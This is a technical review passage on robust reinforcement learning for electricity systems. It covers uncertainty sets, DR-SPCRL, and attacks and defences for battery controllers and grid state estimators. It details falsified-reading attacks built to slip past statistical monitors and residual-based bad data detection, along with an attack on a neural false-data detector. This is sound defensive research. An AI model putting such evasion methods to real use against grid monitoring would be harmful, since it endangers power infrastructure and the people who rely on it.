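Like a box of forecast intervals, a rectangular set can combine worst cases that would not occur together. Suppose the operator plans to sell 1 MWh on Monday evening and buy 1 MWh back on Tuesday evening, and p is unknown but the same on both days. The expected income on Monday and the expected cost on Tuesday are both 20 + 80p euros, so they cancel out for any p. But a rectangular set allows p to differ between the two evenings. The worst case then combines p = 0.3 on Monday, for an income of €44, with p = 0.7 on Tuesday, for a cost of €76. This gives a calculated loss of €32, which no single value of p could cause.

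How unrealistic this is depends on the source of the change. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) relates rectangular models of this kind to games with perfect information, in which the opponent sees the current state and the chosen action before responding. The weather doesn't respond to one battery's decisions, but an attacker who can switch large loads on and off might. A worst case that is too pessimistic for natural changes may therefore be about right for an attack.

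Designers can reduce the pessimism by providing more information about the uncertainty. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) does this by placing a narrow, more likely range inside a wide one. In 3,000 runs of a maze task, the version with the most detailed information beat both the ordinary policy and the plain worst-case policy in almost all the conditions tested.

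### Measuring distance from the normal model

With more than two possible prices, a designer usually estimates a nominal model from data and includes every model within a certain distance of it in the uncertainty set. Researchers often call this *distributionally robust* RL. The choice of distance determines which changes the controller prepares for.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the probabilities themselves change. Moving p from 0.5 to 0.3 gives a KL divergence of 0.082. An outcome with zero probability in the nominal model also has zero probability throughout a KL set. If the model includes only prices seen in the training data, the robust policy cannot account for a new price level.

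The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move from one outcome to another. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.3 shifts 20% of the probability by €80, a distance of €16. The same distance also allows both prices to fall by €16, to €84 and €4. The worst-case value of waiting is €44 in either case, but the Wasserstein set includes prices that never appeared in the data.

Such a set contains infinitely many distributions, so a program cannot check them one by one. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a technique called duality turns the search into a finite convex problem when the nominal model has finitely many outcomes. Standard software can solve such problems efficiently.

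### What the guarantee covers

An exact solution guarantees a minimum average return for every model in the set. A policy that waits because its worst-case average is €44 will still sell for €20 on some evenings. The guarantee also assumes that the controller reads the price and the battery's charge correctly.

The guarantee does not cover distributions outside the set. Suppose the operator can get only €40 now and uses the Wasserstein set with a radius of €16. The robust policy waits, because even the worst case in the set is worth €44. If the evening price then becomes either €42 or €20 with equal probability, waiting earns only €31 on average. The new distribution is €29 from the nominal one, well outside the set.

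Neural networks weaken the guarantee further. The convergence proof requires an exact update of every state, which is possible with a small table but not with dozens of continuous readings. A neural network only estimates the values, and an error in one state spreads to others through the Bellman equation. The program usually approximates the inner minimum as well, so the worst case in training may be milder than the true one. Training may also settle on a policy that small adjustments cannot improve, even though a much better one exists.

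In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) describe a method that leaves a trained controller unchanged and adds a pessimistic look-ahead before each action. For each candidate plan, the program predicts the next states and shifts each prediction, within a set radius, towards a worse outcome. On two simulated robots, this reduced the loss of performance when properties such as mass and friction changed. A larger radius helped up to a point, after which performance fell. They acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee. For a battery operator, the advantage would be that the size of the uncertainty set can be changed without retraining the controller.

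### Enlarging the set during training

A large uncertainty set can leave the controller with little to learn from, as can a strong attack early in training. In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) propose DR-SPCRL, a method that starts with a small KL uncertainty set and enlarges it during training.

It uses a dual formula for the worst-case value of the next state:

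max over β > 0 of [ −β log E(exp(−V(s′)/β)) − βε ].

Here ε is the size of the set. The average E uses only the nominal model, so the program can estimate the worst case from ordinary simulated transitions. In the battery example with ε at 0.082, the best β is about 94 and the formula gives €44, the same as the direct calculation. β also measures how fast the worst-case value falls as ε grows, so raising ε by 0.01 would lower that value by about €0.94.

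Each round of training has four steps:

1. The controller operates in the simulator and the program stores the results.
2. A separate neural network learns to estimate β for each state and action.
3. An ordinary RL algorithm, such as PPO, updates the policy using the worst-case values.
4. The program moves ε towards its target, but slows down or reverses if the average β is high.

As long as β stays positive, the update in step 4 stops before ε reaches the target, so the controller may have trained on a smaller set than the designer specified. Satheesh and colleagues include this gap in their analysis, which shows convergence only to an approximate stationary point, not to the best robust policy.

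The method's reported gain of 24.1% is its average improvement over the second-best method in tests on simulated robots. Satheesh and colleagues trained four robots (Hopper, Half-Cheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid) with PPO, SAC and DDPG, then added random noise to the readings, replaced some actions with random ones or changed the robots' physical properties. None of the tasks involved energy, and no attacker chose the disturbances.

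DR-SPCRL came first or second in 154 of 180 settings, but its advantage varied widely. The table shows average scores (higher is better) in one of DR-SPCRL's best settings and one of its worst.

| Training method | Half-Cheetah with PPO, physical properties changed by up to 50% | Hopper with SAC, strongest noise in readings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 385.5 | 58.7 |
| Full-size set from the start | 477.9 | 66.8 |
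| Set enlarged at a constant rate | 133.7 | 40.3 |
| DR-SPCRL | 935.4 | 48.0 |

With only five training runs per method, the differences in the last column are within the margin of error. The Half-Cheetah result is much clearer.

It is less clear that the gains came from solving the robust MDP. Satheesh and colleagues describe the robots' normal dynamics as deterministic, so each action in a given state has only one possible result. A KL set around a deterministic model contains no other model, because every other result has zero probability. In theory, the robust problem is therefore identical to the ordinary one. The improvement probably came from how the training program approximates the formula, and Satheesh and colleagues credit a regularising effect that encourages exploration.

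Electricity prices are random, so the KL set would have a real effect there, and its size would have to be chosen carefully. Satheesh and colleagues set ε to 1. In the battery example, a set of that size would include p = 0, where a low price is certain, because its KL divergence from the nominal model is only 0.69.

### Energy studies that solve a robust MDP

Flexible demand was an early application. *Stochastic and Distributionally Robust Load Ensemble Control* (2019) models a large group of thermostatically controlled devices, such as air conditioners, as an MDP with uncertain transition probabilities. One version assumes that the errors in these probabilities are normally distributed. Another uses a Wasserstein set built from past data and requires less knowledge of the errors.

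Zhao, Raut and colleagues (2026), in *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Enhancing Power System Resilience during Wildfires*, use a robust MDP to decide which lines to switch off when fire risk is high. A line in the danger zone that the fire has not yet reached stays in service for the next period with probability

g − b|f|,

where g is its probability of surviving with no load, f is the power it carries and b is the extra risk per unit of power. If g is 0.98 and b is 0.01 per megawatt, a line carrying 5 MW has a 93% chance of staying in service. The operator's own decisions therefore change the transition probabilities.

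Zhao and colleagues define the uncertainty set as a list of candidate transition models and all mixtures of them. The average result of a mixture can't be worse than its worst component's, so the program only has to compare the candidates. Instead of deep RL, the program uses approximate dynamic programming, which learns the long-term value of network conditions from simulated fires.

On networks of 54 and 138 buses, the policy cost substantially less than optimising each hour separately. But the hour-by-hour method neither plans ahead nor accounts for the worst case, so planning alone may explain the saving.

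The closest of these studies to battery dispatch involves electric taxis. In *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train a SAC controller to assign vehicles to customers, move idle vehicles and schedule charging. The uncertainty set covers demand and travel times in a simulated city based on New York taxi data. It uses a Wasserstein distance that counts a change spread smoothly over neighbouring areas as smaller than an isolated jump. This excludes many unlikely combinations, which should make the policy less conservative. But each training update still uses its own worst case, so some of the pessimism of rectangularity remains.

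An optimisation program then adjusts the controller's proposed actions to keep them within the limits of the batteries, chargers and local feeder. The complete system earned $1.22 million, compared with $0.58–0.70 million for the alternatives, and never exceeded the feeder limit.

The optimisation program enforces the feeder limit directly, so the lack of violations is not evidence that the robust training works. The profit is at least 74% higher than that of the alternatives, a surprisingly large gain for a method that prepares for bad conditions. Much of the gain may come from the optimisation program, which also maximises revenue at every step. Isolating the effect of the uncertainty set would require shrinking it to zero and leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

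Research on frequency control has concentrated instead on keeping the grid stable after a sudden mismatch between supply and demand. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists methods that correct unsafe actions, penalise broken limits or use Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a system settles after a disturbance. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) describes earlier work that restricts the neural network to forms that keep the grid stable. These methods don't find the best policy for the worst model in a set.

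### Other meanings of "robust"

Many energy papers use "robust" for methods that would make different decisions from a robust MDP. The battery example shows how much the meaning matters:

| Method | Assumption about p | Value given to waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.5 | €60 | Wait |
| Training on varied scenarios | Random, spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 | €60 | Wait |
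| Risk-averse, using the worst half of outcomes | 0.5 | €20 | Sell |
| Robust MDP | Worst value from 0.3 to 0.7 | €44 | Sell |

Herremans and colleagues point out that training on varied scenarios, known as domain randomisation, still optimises the average result. This helps a controller cope with unfamiliar conditions but does not make it prioritise the worst ones.

A risk-averse controller gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known exactly. If p is known to be 0.6, waiting is worth €68 on average, but the worst half of outcomes averages only €36, so the risk-averse controller sells for €50. A robust MDP policy protects only against uncertainty about p, so it waits.

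*Diffusion-Modeled Reinforcement Learning for Carbon and Risk-Aware Microgrid Optimization* (2025) penalises the most expensive scenarios, which it describes as improving "worst-case robustness". The penalty is conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) also schedules a microgrid to limit bad outcomes, using a single set of transition probabilities estimated from data. Neither method optimises over a set of possible transition models.

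*Role of reinforcement learning for risk-based robust control of cyber-physical energy systems* (2023) compares model-free RL, model-based RL, a hybrid of the two, and hierarchical RL. It tests several methods on simulated buildings with one or more heating and cooling zones, under risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking settings. The comparison helps a designer choose a method and an attitude to risk, but it doesn't measure protection against the worst model in an uncertainty set.

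The term also appears outside RL. *An End-to-End Approach for Microgrid Probabilistic Forecasting and Robust Operation* (2025) uses two-stage robust optimisation. The program makes a schedule, finds the wind, solar and demand values that would harm it most, adds them to its list of scenarios and makes a new schedule. This is a real worst-case calculation, but it produces a schedule instead of a learned policy.

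### Stress-augmented dispatch during the 2020 lockdown

In *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage*, Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026) tested a battery controller on a real change in the market. They trained it on varied scenarios rather than solving a robust MDP. They cite the 24.1% gain from DR-SPCRL as background.

The simulated battery holds 10 MWh and can charge or discharge at up to 2.5 MW. A PPO controller sets the battery's power once an hour, using New York electricity data and forecasts for the next 24 hours. Training began with data from 2018 and 2019. In two later phases, Chen and colleagues added artificial disturbances, including unusual prices and demand, to 5% and then 10% of the training. They based these disturbances on data from 2012 to 2017. For each controller, they kept the version with the best result on the weaker of two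 measures, normal profit and performance under stress.

The first test period ran from 1 February to 21 March 2020. The second ran from 1 April to 7 June, during New York's pandemic lockdown, when the average gap between high and low prices within 24 hours fell to 27.8% of its level in training. The table shows the average profit over two weeks, after deducting an assumed cost of $10 per megawatt-hour through the battery.

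| Controller | Before lockdown | During lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left idle | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| Fixed price thresholds | −$244.98 | −$258.60 |
| Predictive control, ignoring battery wear | −$400.11 | −$685.51 |
| Predictive control, including battery wear | $36.77 | $22.94 |
| PPO | $30.59 | $16.45 |
| PPO with economic advice | $30.59 | $18.04 |

Predictive control, a conventional method, plans the next 24 hours from a forecast, carries out the first step and then plans again. When it accounted for battery wear, it earned more than PPO in both periods. The lockdown gap of about $4.90 is small compared with the standard deviation of $10.33 across the five PPO training runs. Chen and colleagues therefore don't claim that either method is reliably better during lockdown, and explicitly reject the conclusion that RL is superior.

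The much larger losses in the table came from trading too often. Over two weeks of lockdown, PPO with advice moved 2.18 MWh through a 10 MWh battery, while predictive control that ignored wear moved 77.14 MWh. A controller could avoid most losses in this market by leaving the battery idle, so the test provides little evidence about whether it can trade profitably in changed conditions.

The experiment also can't show whether the artificial disturbances helped. Another training variant averaged only $9.71 during lockdown, but it differed from the main controller in more than one way. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the disturbances as part of the set-up and make no claim about their effect. To measure it, they would need to train otherwise identical controllers with and without the disturbances.

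Poorer forecasts reduced PPO's earnings more than those of predictive control. In a separate test on one-week periods, PPO earned about $18 with forecasts based on daily or weekly patterns, but only $8.91 with a forecast that assumed conditions would not change. Earnings from predictive control fell from $22.74 to $16.71. Even without an attacker, PPO evidently remained sensitive to forecast quality despite being trained on disturbed data.

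The study gives clearer evidence for its two physical safeguards. A mask removes actions that would overcharge or over-discharge the battery or change its power too quickly, and a backup program corrects any infeasible action that still gets through. In the lockdown tests with the mask off, each controller requested an infeasible action in about 2,259 of 6,720 hourly decisions, and the backup corrected all of them. With both safeguards off, the battery exceeded its limit on power changes about 23 times per controller. With the mask on, the battery never exceeded this limit and the backup was never needed.

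## A building battery: detection and robust training tested on the same controller

Researchers usually test one kind of defence at a time, each on a different controller, so the results are hard to compare. In 2024, Broda-Milian and colleagues tested three defences on the same task, in which a controller runs a household battery while an attacker falsifies the readings. They checked the readings statistically, trained the controller against an adversary, and gave it a coarser choice of battery settings. Broda-Milian's master's thesis, *The ART of CityLearn* (2024), describes the same experiments in more detail.

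### One battery in a simulated district

CityLearn is a simulator for demand response, which means changing when customers use electricity, and how much, to suit the grid. RL controllers in CityLearn charge and discharge the energy storage in a group of buildings. According to *CityLearn* (2020), the paper that introduced the simulator, it overrides a controller's actions where necessary to meet every building's heating and cooling needs. A bad policy therefore affects the buildings' electricity use but doesn't leave them too hot or too cold.

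Broda-Milian and colleagues used the version from a 2022 competition, which has up to five homes with solar panels and batteries and draws on measurements from California. Their controller managed the battery of one home. Every hour for a simulated year, it received 31 numbers, including the time, weather, electricity price, household load and battery charge. Some were forecasts for 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead.

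The simulator scores each controller against the same home without a controller, so a score below 1 is an improvement. The researchers trained a PPO controller with 20 possible battery settings and a SAC controller that could choose any setting in a continuous range. With no attack, the PPO controller scored 0.88 for electricity consumption, a saving of 12%, and 0.89 for daily peaks. It scored 1.09 for ramping, the size of hour-to-hour swings in demand, so it made those swings 9% larger. The SAC controller performed almost identically overall.

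### Why changing an action may do little harm

The simplest white-box attack changed about 99% of the PPO controller's actions but raised its consumption score only from 0.88 to 0.91. Most of the new actions were close to the original ones, such as charging the battery slightly more than planned. The share of actions that an attack changes is therefore a poor measure of its harm.

At the other extreme, the researchers trained a second policy to waste as much electricity as possible and altered the readings until the controller copied that policy. Consumption rose to 3.27, more than three times the level without a controller. But this attack changed temperature readings by several degrees every hour, which would be easy to notice.

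The paper's own method, the *bifurcation attack*, falls between the two. It puts all charging actions in one group and all discharging actions in another, then looks for a small change in the readings that moves the controller from one group to the other. The attacker doesn't need to force one particular action, so smaller changes are enough. The table compares it with a direct attack that pushes the action away from the original. Both attacks used projected gradient descent (PGD) and could change each reading by up to 5% of its range.

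| Controller and attack | Electricity consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping | Hours with charging and discharging reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous SAC, direct attack | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 27% |
| Continuous SAC, bifurcation attack | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.06 | 95.7% |
| Discrete PPO, direct attack | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 4.2% |
| Discrete PPO, bifurcation attack | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.52 | 26.1% |

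Under the bifurcation attack, the home with the SAC controller used 24% more electricity than it would have with no controller. The PPO controller still saved 4%, although its peaks and swings were worse than with no controller.

### Comparing altered readings with the true ones

To find out whether a monitor could notice such an attack, the researchers used *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The test needs a measure of similarity between two readings. A common choice, and the one used here, is the Gaussian kernel

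k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical readings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how fast it falls. In its usual squared form, the discrepancy between sets X and Y is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y).

The first two terms measure similarity within each set, and the last measures similarity between the sets. If all three averages are 0.6, the result is 0. If the average between the sets is 0.5 instead, the result is 0.2. The researchers also estimated a p-value by repeating the calculation on 10,000 resampled sets. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution.

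They first needed a baseline for the test on clean data. When they split the clean data by month, week, day, or odd and even hours, the test detected two different distributions, because weather and electricity use vary with the season and the time of day. They then put 12 randomly chosen hours from each day in one half and the other 12 in the second, and repeated this 100 times to get a normal range for the MMD and p-value.

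They then designed a stealthy version of the bifurcation attack. It could change most readings by up to 3% of their range, which is 0.8 °C for outdoor temperature and 3 percentage points for battery charge. It did not change the time or solar generation, barely changed net consumption, and kept every reading within its normal limits. The last restriction alone cut the damage by more than a third, but without it some readings became impossible, such as negative sunlight.

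| Controller and attack | Largest change | MMD (×10⁻⁴) | p-value | Within clean range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, all readings open to attack | 5% | 5.4 | 0.00001 | No |
| SAC, time readings left alone | 5% | 3.8 | 0.0047 | No |
| SAC, stealthy attack | 3% | 2.3 | 0.39 | Yes |
| PPO, time, solar generation and net consumption left alone | 3% | 1.7 | 0.98 | Yes |

The stealthy attack passed the test but still raised the SAC controller's electricity use by nearly 10%. Its MMD was lower than that of any of the 100 clean splits. This doesn't show that the altered readings looked more normal than real ones, because each altered reading is a slightly shifted copy of the true reading for the same hour, while the two halves of a clean split contain different hours.

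This way of testing is also far from what an operator could do, because the researchers compared a whole year of readings at once with the true ones. An operator could compare new readings only with past ones, and the test had already reported a difference between clean months. New electric vehicles or a change in the weather could also raise the MMD. Broda-Milian and colleagues acknowledge these limits and did not try to identify individual false readings.

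### Checking changes from one hour to the next

The attack alters each hour's readings separately, so it might raise the temperature by 0.8 °C in one hour and lower it by 0.8 °C in the next. Each value is plausible, but the jump between them is 1.6 °C larger than the real change. Under the stealthy attack, temperature and net consumption changed about 1.5 times as much from hour to hour as in the clean data.

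The researchers found that 97.6% of the changes between altered readings stayed within the range seen in the clean year. This seems to favour the attacker, but perhaps less so in a long attack. If the figure counts hourly steps, the other 2.4% amounts to about 210 changes a year, or one every 42 hours on average. A simple alarm set at the edge of the clean range would then catch a continuous attack within days. But the range came from the same year's true readings, so the alarm could not have gone off falsely that year. A new year's true readings would include some changes outside the range, and the researchers did not measure how many.

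The MMD test clearly distinguished the stealthy attack from the clean data when the researchers applied it to the sizes of these changes instead of the readings. The MMD was 35 × 10⁻⁴, about 15 times the value for the readings, and the p-value was zero to the precision reported. This test again used a whole year of data and the true readings.

A monitor could also watch for forecasts that become less accurate at the same time as the controller's performance falls. An attacker could lower the forecast of the next day's temperature and then raise the reading on that day, which would increase the forecast error. Broda-Milian found that the stealthy attack increased the average temperature forecast error by 0.75 °C, with a maximum increase of 1.6 °C.

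An adaptive attacker could respond by limiting how much each altered reading differs from the previous one, or by making forecasts and later readings agree. The attacks in this study did neither. These constraints would probably reduce the damage further, but the size of the reduction would have to be tested. Detectors based on grid physics would restrict the attacker differently, by checking whether readings from different places are consistent with each other.

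### Alternating training with a learned adversary

The researchers also tried to make the controller itself more robust, using *alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA), a method from Zhang and colleagues. In the building experiments, it worked as follows:

1. The controller trains for a while without an attack.
2. The program freezes the controller and trains an adversary. The adversary sees the true readings and chooses a change to each one within a fixed limit. Its reward is −r, where r is the controller's reward.
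3. The program freezes the adversary and trains the controller on the altered readings.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, so each side adapts to the other's latest policy.

Freezing one side gives the other a stable problem to learn. The adversary in ATLA can look for weaknesses again after each change to the controller, unlike the fixed adversary in Pan and colleagues' defence. The method also works with standard RL algorithms, which is why Broda-Milian and colleagues chose it.

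The limits on the adversary were hard to set. Broda-Milian first tried to make the adversary keep its changes small by reducing its reward as they grew, but it never learned to do so. Broda-Milian then set a fixed limit for each reading, based on the largest hourly changes in the clean data. Against this adversary, the controller learned never to charge or discharge the battery, so false readings could do no harm but the battery was useless. Limits a little over half that size allowed the controller to learn, but halving those limits made the adversary too weak to have much effect.

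The final limits still let the adversary change the outdoor temperature by about 4 °C and the battery charge by 32 percentage points, compared with 0.8 °C and 3 points in the stealthy attack. The controller was therefore trained against attacks that even a basic monitor might detect, which may explain part of its loss in normal performance.

More training between switches also helped. With 20 episodes per turn, the PPO controller was still improving when the adversary's turn began, so Broda-Milian raised the number to 100. The best controller trained against an untrained adversary, whose changes were essentially random, before facing a trained one.

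The same approach failed with SAC. The controller could adapt to an adversary with half the limits, but its performance collapsed after the adversary's next update. Li and colleagues, however, made a SAC scheduler more resistant to false readings by training it with a smoothness penalty and false readings that grew gradually. This suggests that a gentler method can make SAC more robust, although the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

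### What ATLA saved and what it cost

ATLA nearly eliminated the damage from a learned adversary that neither the ordinary controller nor the ATLA controller had trained against. It also reduced the damage from every white-box attack in the comparison. But the ATLA controller used more electricity than the ordinary controller in normal operation. It also used more under the simplest attack, even though that attack did it less damage.

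Broda-Milian and colleagues show ATLA's clean and attacked consumption only in charts, but their other numbers limit how much it could have helped against the stealthy attack. That attack raised the ordinary PPO controller's consumption score by only 0.025, from 0.88 to about 0.905. Even if the attack had not raised ATLA's consumption at all, ATLA would have used less electricity than the attacked PPO controller only if its clean score was below about 0.905.

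The ATLA controller did better on other measures under attack, with lower costs, smaller peaks and smaller swings in demand than the ordinary controller, although it did worse on all three in normal operation. The researchers do not generally recommend ATLA against white-box attacks in CityLearn, but they suggest it could make sense for a large storage plant that affects the wider grid.

The case for ATLA is stronger against the black-box attack, which relies on an imitation of the controller. Adding the bifurcation method to this attack increased the damage less than half as much for the ATLA controller as for the ordinary one. This kind of attack may also be more likely in practice, because the attacker does not need a copy of the controller.

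The stealthy attack changed 44.7% of the ATLA controller's actions, compared with 39.0% of the ordinary controller's, but the ATLA controller's new actions did less harm. Broda-Milian also estimated how much each reading influenced the two controllers. The ATLA controller relied more on the time, which the adversary could not alter, and less on battery charge and household load. This is sensible when meters are unreliable, but it also makes the controller less able to respond to real changes in household demand.

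Both controllers used ordinary neural networks, which take only the current readings as input. Zhang and colleagues had also tested ATLA with a network that retains information from earlier inputs. A controller with this kind of memory could in principle detect an implausible jump in temperature, so it might combine some of the benefits of robust training and detection.

An earlier study also used ATLA in CityLearn, to protect several buildings controlled by a multi-agent algorithm called MARLISA. Broda-Milian reports that the study used SAC for both the controller and the adversary, switching training between them every 20 episodes, and found that it helped to train without an adversary first. ATLA can therefore work with SAC in some CityLearn tasks, although the combination failed on the single battery.

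*Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a review of attacks on learned grid controllers, describes what appears to be the same study. In the experiment, one malicious agent alters its own readings to mislead the other buildings, which use them to coordinate their decisions. Ramping was 41.43% higher than without an attack, which shows that an attacker may be able to disrupt a group of buildings through just one of them. This figure measures the threat and not the benefit of ATLA.

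### Twenty battery settings instead of a continuous range

The most effective defence in the study was the simplest one. The PPO controller, which chose from 20 settings spaced about a tenth of the battery's capacity apart, was much harder to mislead than the SAC controller, which chose from a continuous range. The two also used different learning algorithms, so the researchers trained a continuous PPO controller to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the action choice. The table shows how much the stealthy attack worsened each score.

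| Increase in score under the stealthy attack | Discrete PPO | Continuous PPO | Continuous SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumption | 0.025 | 0.104 | 0.085 |
| Daily peaks | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.273 |
| Ramping | 0.142 | 0.156 | 0.123 |

For electricity consumption, the type of action mattered most. Switching PPO from continuous to discrete actions cut the damage by about three-quarters, while SAC and continuous PPO had similar losses. For daily peaks, the algorithm mattered more, since SAC's loss was about three times that of continuous PPO. For ramping, discrete actions gave little protection, and SAC did slightly better than either version of PPO.

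The benefit likely arises because a continuous controller's output shifts a little with almost any change in the readings. A discrete controller picks the setting with the highest score, so its action changes only when a different setting scores highest. Small changes in the readings can still change the action, as the attack that altered 99% of actions showed, but the new setting is often close to the old one.

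The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the action space. Continuous PPO was difficult to train and often learned to leave the battery idle. It needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward function to reach a similar level of electricity consumption, and either difference could have affected its robustness. The table also includes only one controller of each type, so it does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

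After the researchers tuned the number of settings, the discrete PPO controller performed almost as well in normal operation as SAC with the same amount of training. A home battery tolerates coarse control, though, because small errors in its charging rate have little effect on the year's electricity use. A device that needs fine adjustments could lose more accuracy, and large jumps between settings could increase wear or disturb the grid.

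Coarser actions also don't guarantee protection against larger attacks. The attack that forced the battery to copy a wasteful policy raised the discrete controller's consumption to 3.27. Chung and Zhang's undefended voltage controller also had only discrete settings, yet PGD caused thousands of voltage violations. That attack had a much larger budget relative to normal variations in voltage, and a wrong setting for one device could affect many buses.

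### The price of staying hidden

The attacks that did the most damage to the battery controllers were also the easiest to detect. With changes of up to 5%, the bifurcation attack raised the SAC controller's consumption score to 1.24, but the MMD test detected it. The stealthy attack escaped detection but raised the score by only 0.085. If SAC's clean score was about 0.88, like PPO's, the stealthy attack did roughly three-quarters less damage than the bifurcation attack. Under the stealthy attack, the home still used less electricity than it would have without the controller.

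Detection is useful even when it doesn't catch every attack, because a monitor can force the attacker to make smaller changes. Discrete actions reduce the harm those changes do. For the discrete PPO controller, a white-box attacker limited to stealthy changes could increase electricity use by only about 3%.

A damaging black-box attack is harder to hide. The attack based on an imitation of the controller had to change each reading by about 13% of its range to wipe out the discrete controller's electricity savings, and the researchers consider changes above 3% statistically detectable in CityLearn. The continuous controllers lost their savings at only 5% to 6%, which is still above the 3% threshold but much closer to it. Random noise had no significant effect even at 20%, so testing a controller with noise alone would greatly underestimate its vulnerability.

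These comparisons assume that the attacker alters readings throughout the year and wants to waste electricity. An attacker who wants to cause a blackout might need to control many batteries at once for only a few hours of peak demand. Broda-Milian and colleagues cite a simulation of the Polish grid in which well-timed control of less than 5% of total demand could cause cascading failures. A few large changes to the readings might barely affect a statistic calculated over 8,760 hours, so a monitor would have to recognise them within an hour or two. CityLearn does not model the wider grid, so these experiments cannot show how many false readings such an attack would need.

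## False data on feeders and virtual power plants: detecting manipulated inputs

The maximum mean discrepancy test on the household battery needed the true readings for comparison, but an operator has only the readings that arrive. A control room can check whether these readings are physically consistent with each other. An attacker who knows the grid can pass that check, so researchers have added learned detectors and methods that deliberately change something in the system and check whether the readings respond as expected. They have tested most of these defenses on the control room's estimate of grid conditions rather than on the inputs to an RL controller.

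### How bad data detection works, and how false data gets past it

A control room program called a state estimator calculates the most likely condition of the grid from the available readings. In a simplified linear model,

z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of m readings and x is the list of n unknown voltage angles, which determine how power flows. The matrix H depends on the layout and electrical properties of the lines, and e is the meter error. The estimator finds the x̂ that best fits the readings, giving more weight to accurate meters. It then calculates the *residual*,

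r = z − Hx̂,

which is the part of the readings that the estimate can't explain. If the residual is larger than a threshold, the program reports bad data. The operator sets the threshold according to how many false alarms are acceptable.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection*, use an example with three buses joined in a triangle by identical lines. The flows on the lines must satisfy

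P₁₂ − P₁₃ + P₂₃ = 0.

Flows of 20, 50 and 30 MW fit this relation. If the meter on line 2–3 fails and reads 45 MW instead of 30 MW, the readings are off by 15 MW. The best estimate spreads this error evenly, leaving a residual of 5 MW on each line, and the program raises an alarm.

If an attacker adds 10 MW to each of the readings for lines 1–2 and 1–3, the three readings become 30, 60 and 30 MW, which fit the relation. The residual is therefore zero, and the operators wrongly conclude that bus 1 is sending out 90 MW instead of 70 MW.

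The same trick works on any grid. If the attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any change in the voltage angles, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c and the residual becomes

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂,

exactly what it was before. Liu, Ning and Reiter described this attack in 2009. An attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find such a change, whichever meters they are, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*. The triangle has three readings and two unknown angles (the third is the reference), so two meters are enough. On a larger grid, a carefully chosen set can be smaller than this rule suggests.

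The residual test needs more readings than unknowns, and many distribution feeders have too few meters for that. With only four measurements on a 33-bus network, as in one of Liu, Guo and Xu's experiments, the residual cannot be used to detect false data.

On a well-metered feeder, the residual could still restrict an attacker like the one in Chung and Zhang's tests. They did not test how much damage that attacker could still do to their RL controller if limited to changes of the form Hc.

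### Neural networks that look for false data

A learned detector compares readings with patterns in past data, so it may flag false data that satisfies the grid equations but looks unusual. Li, Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on 30,000 simulated sets of readings from the IEEE 118-bus grid, half of them falsified. Each set contained 186 line flows, and the false data averaged about 5% the size of the true readings. The network classified 98.9% of the test sets correctly and caught 98.6% of the falsified ones, a measure called *recall*.

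They then attacked the detector itself. Starting from a falsified set of readings, their program repeatedly:

1. calculated which change would make the detector more likely to classify the readings as normal;
2. adjusted that change to satisfy the grid equations, so that the residual stayed the same;
3. added it to the readings and checked whether the detector still raised an alarm.

This white-box attack reduced recall to less than 20%. The table shows the range across three step sizes for the original detector and for one also trained on adversarial readings.

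| Meters under the attacker's control (of 186) | Recall, ordinary detector | Recall, adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.9–3.9% | 5.9–15% |
| 80 | 10.9–18.9% | 43.1–47.2% |
| 85 | 3.9–7.0% | 61.0–63.9% |
| 90 | 3.9–12.9% | 62.2–69.3% |

Adversarial training helped, but the detector still missed at least 30% of the attacks in every case. Adversarial training also increased training time from 10 seconds to about 650 and lowered overall accuracy to 96.5%. It forced the attacker to make larger extra changes. This hinders someone who wants to inject one specific error, such as a shift in a market price, but not someone who only wants to cause a large error.

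Li, Yang and colleagues also tried to train a second network to recognise adversarial readings, but its training didn't converge. Adversarial images can stand out from natural ones, but adversarial grid readings are another kind of false data that satisfies the same equations.

Their own proposal inserts zeros at a random position in the list of readings before the detector processes it, so an attacker who has tailored a change to one arrangement will usually face another. They report that this greatly weakens the attack with little loss of normal accuracy. But an attacker who knows about the scheme could look for a change that works across many arrangements, and the number of arrangements is limited.

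These tests covered only state estimation. If the detector screened the inputs to an RL controller, an attacker would have to fool both the detector and the policy with the same readings, which might be harder than fooling either alone.

### Falsifications small enough to pass as noise

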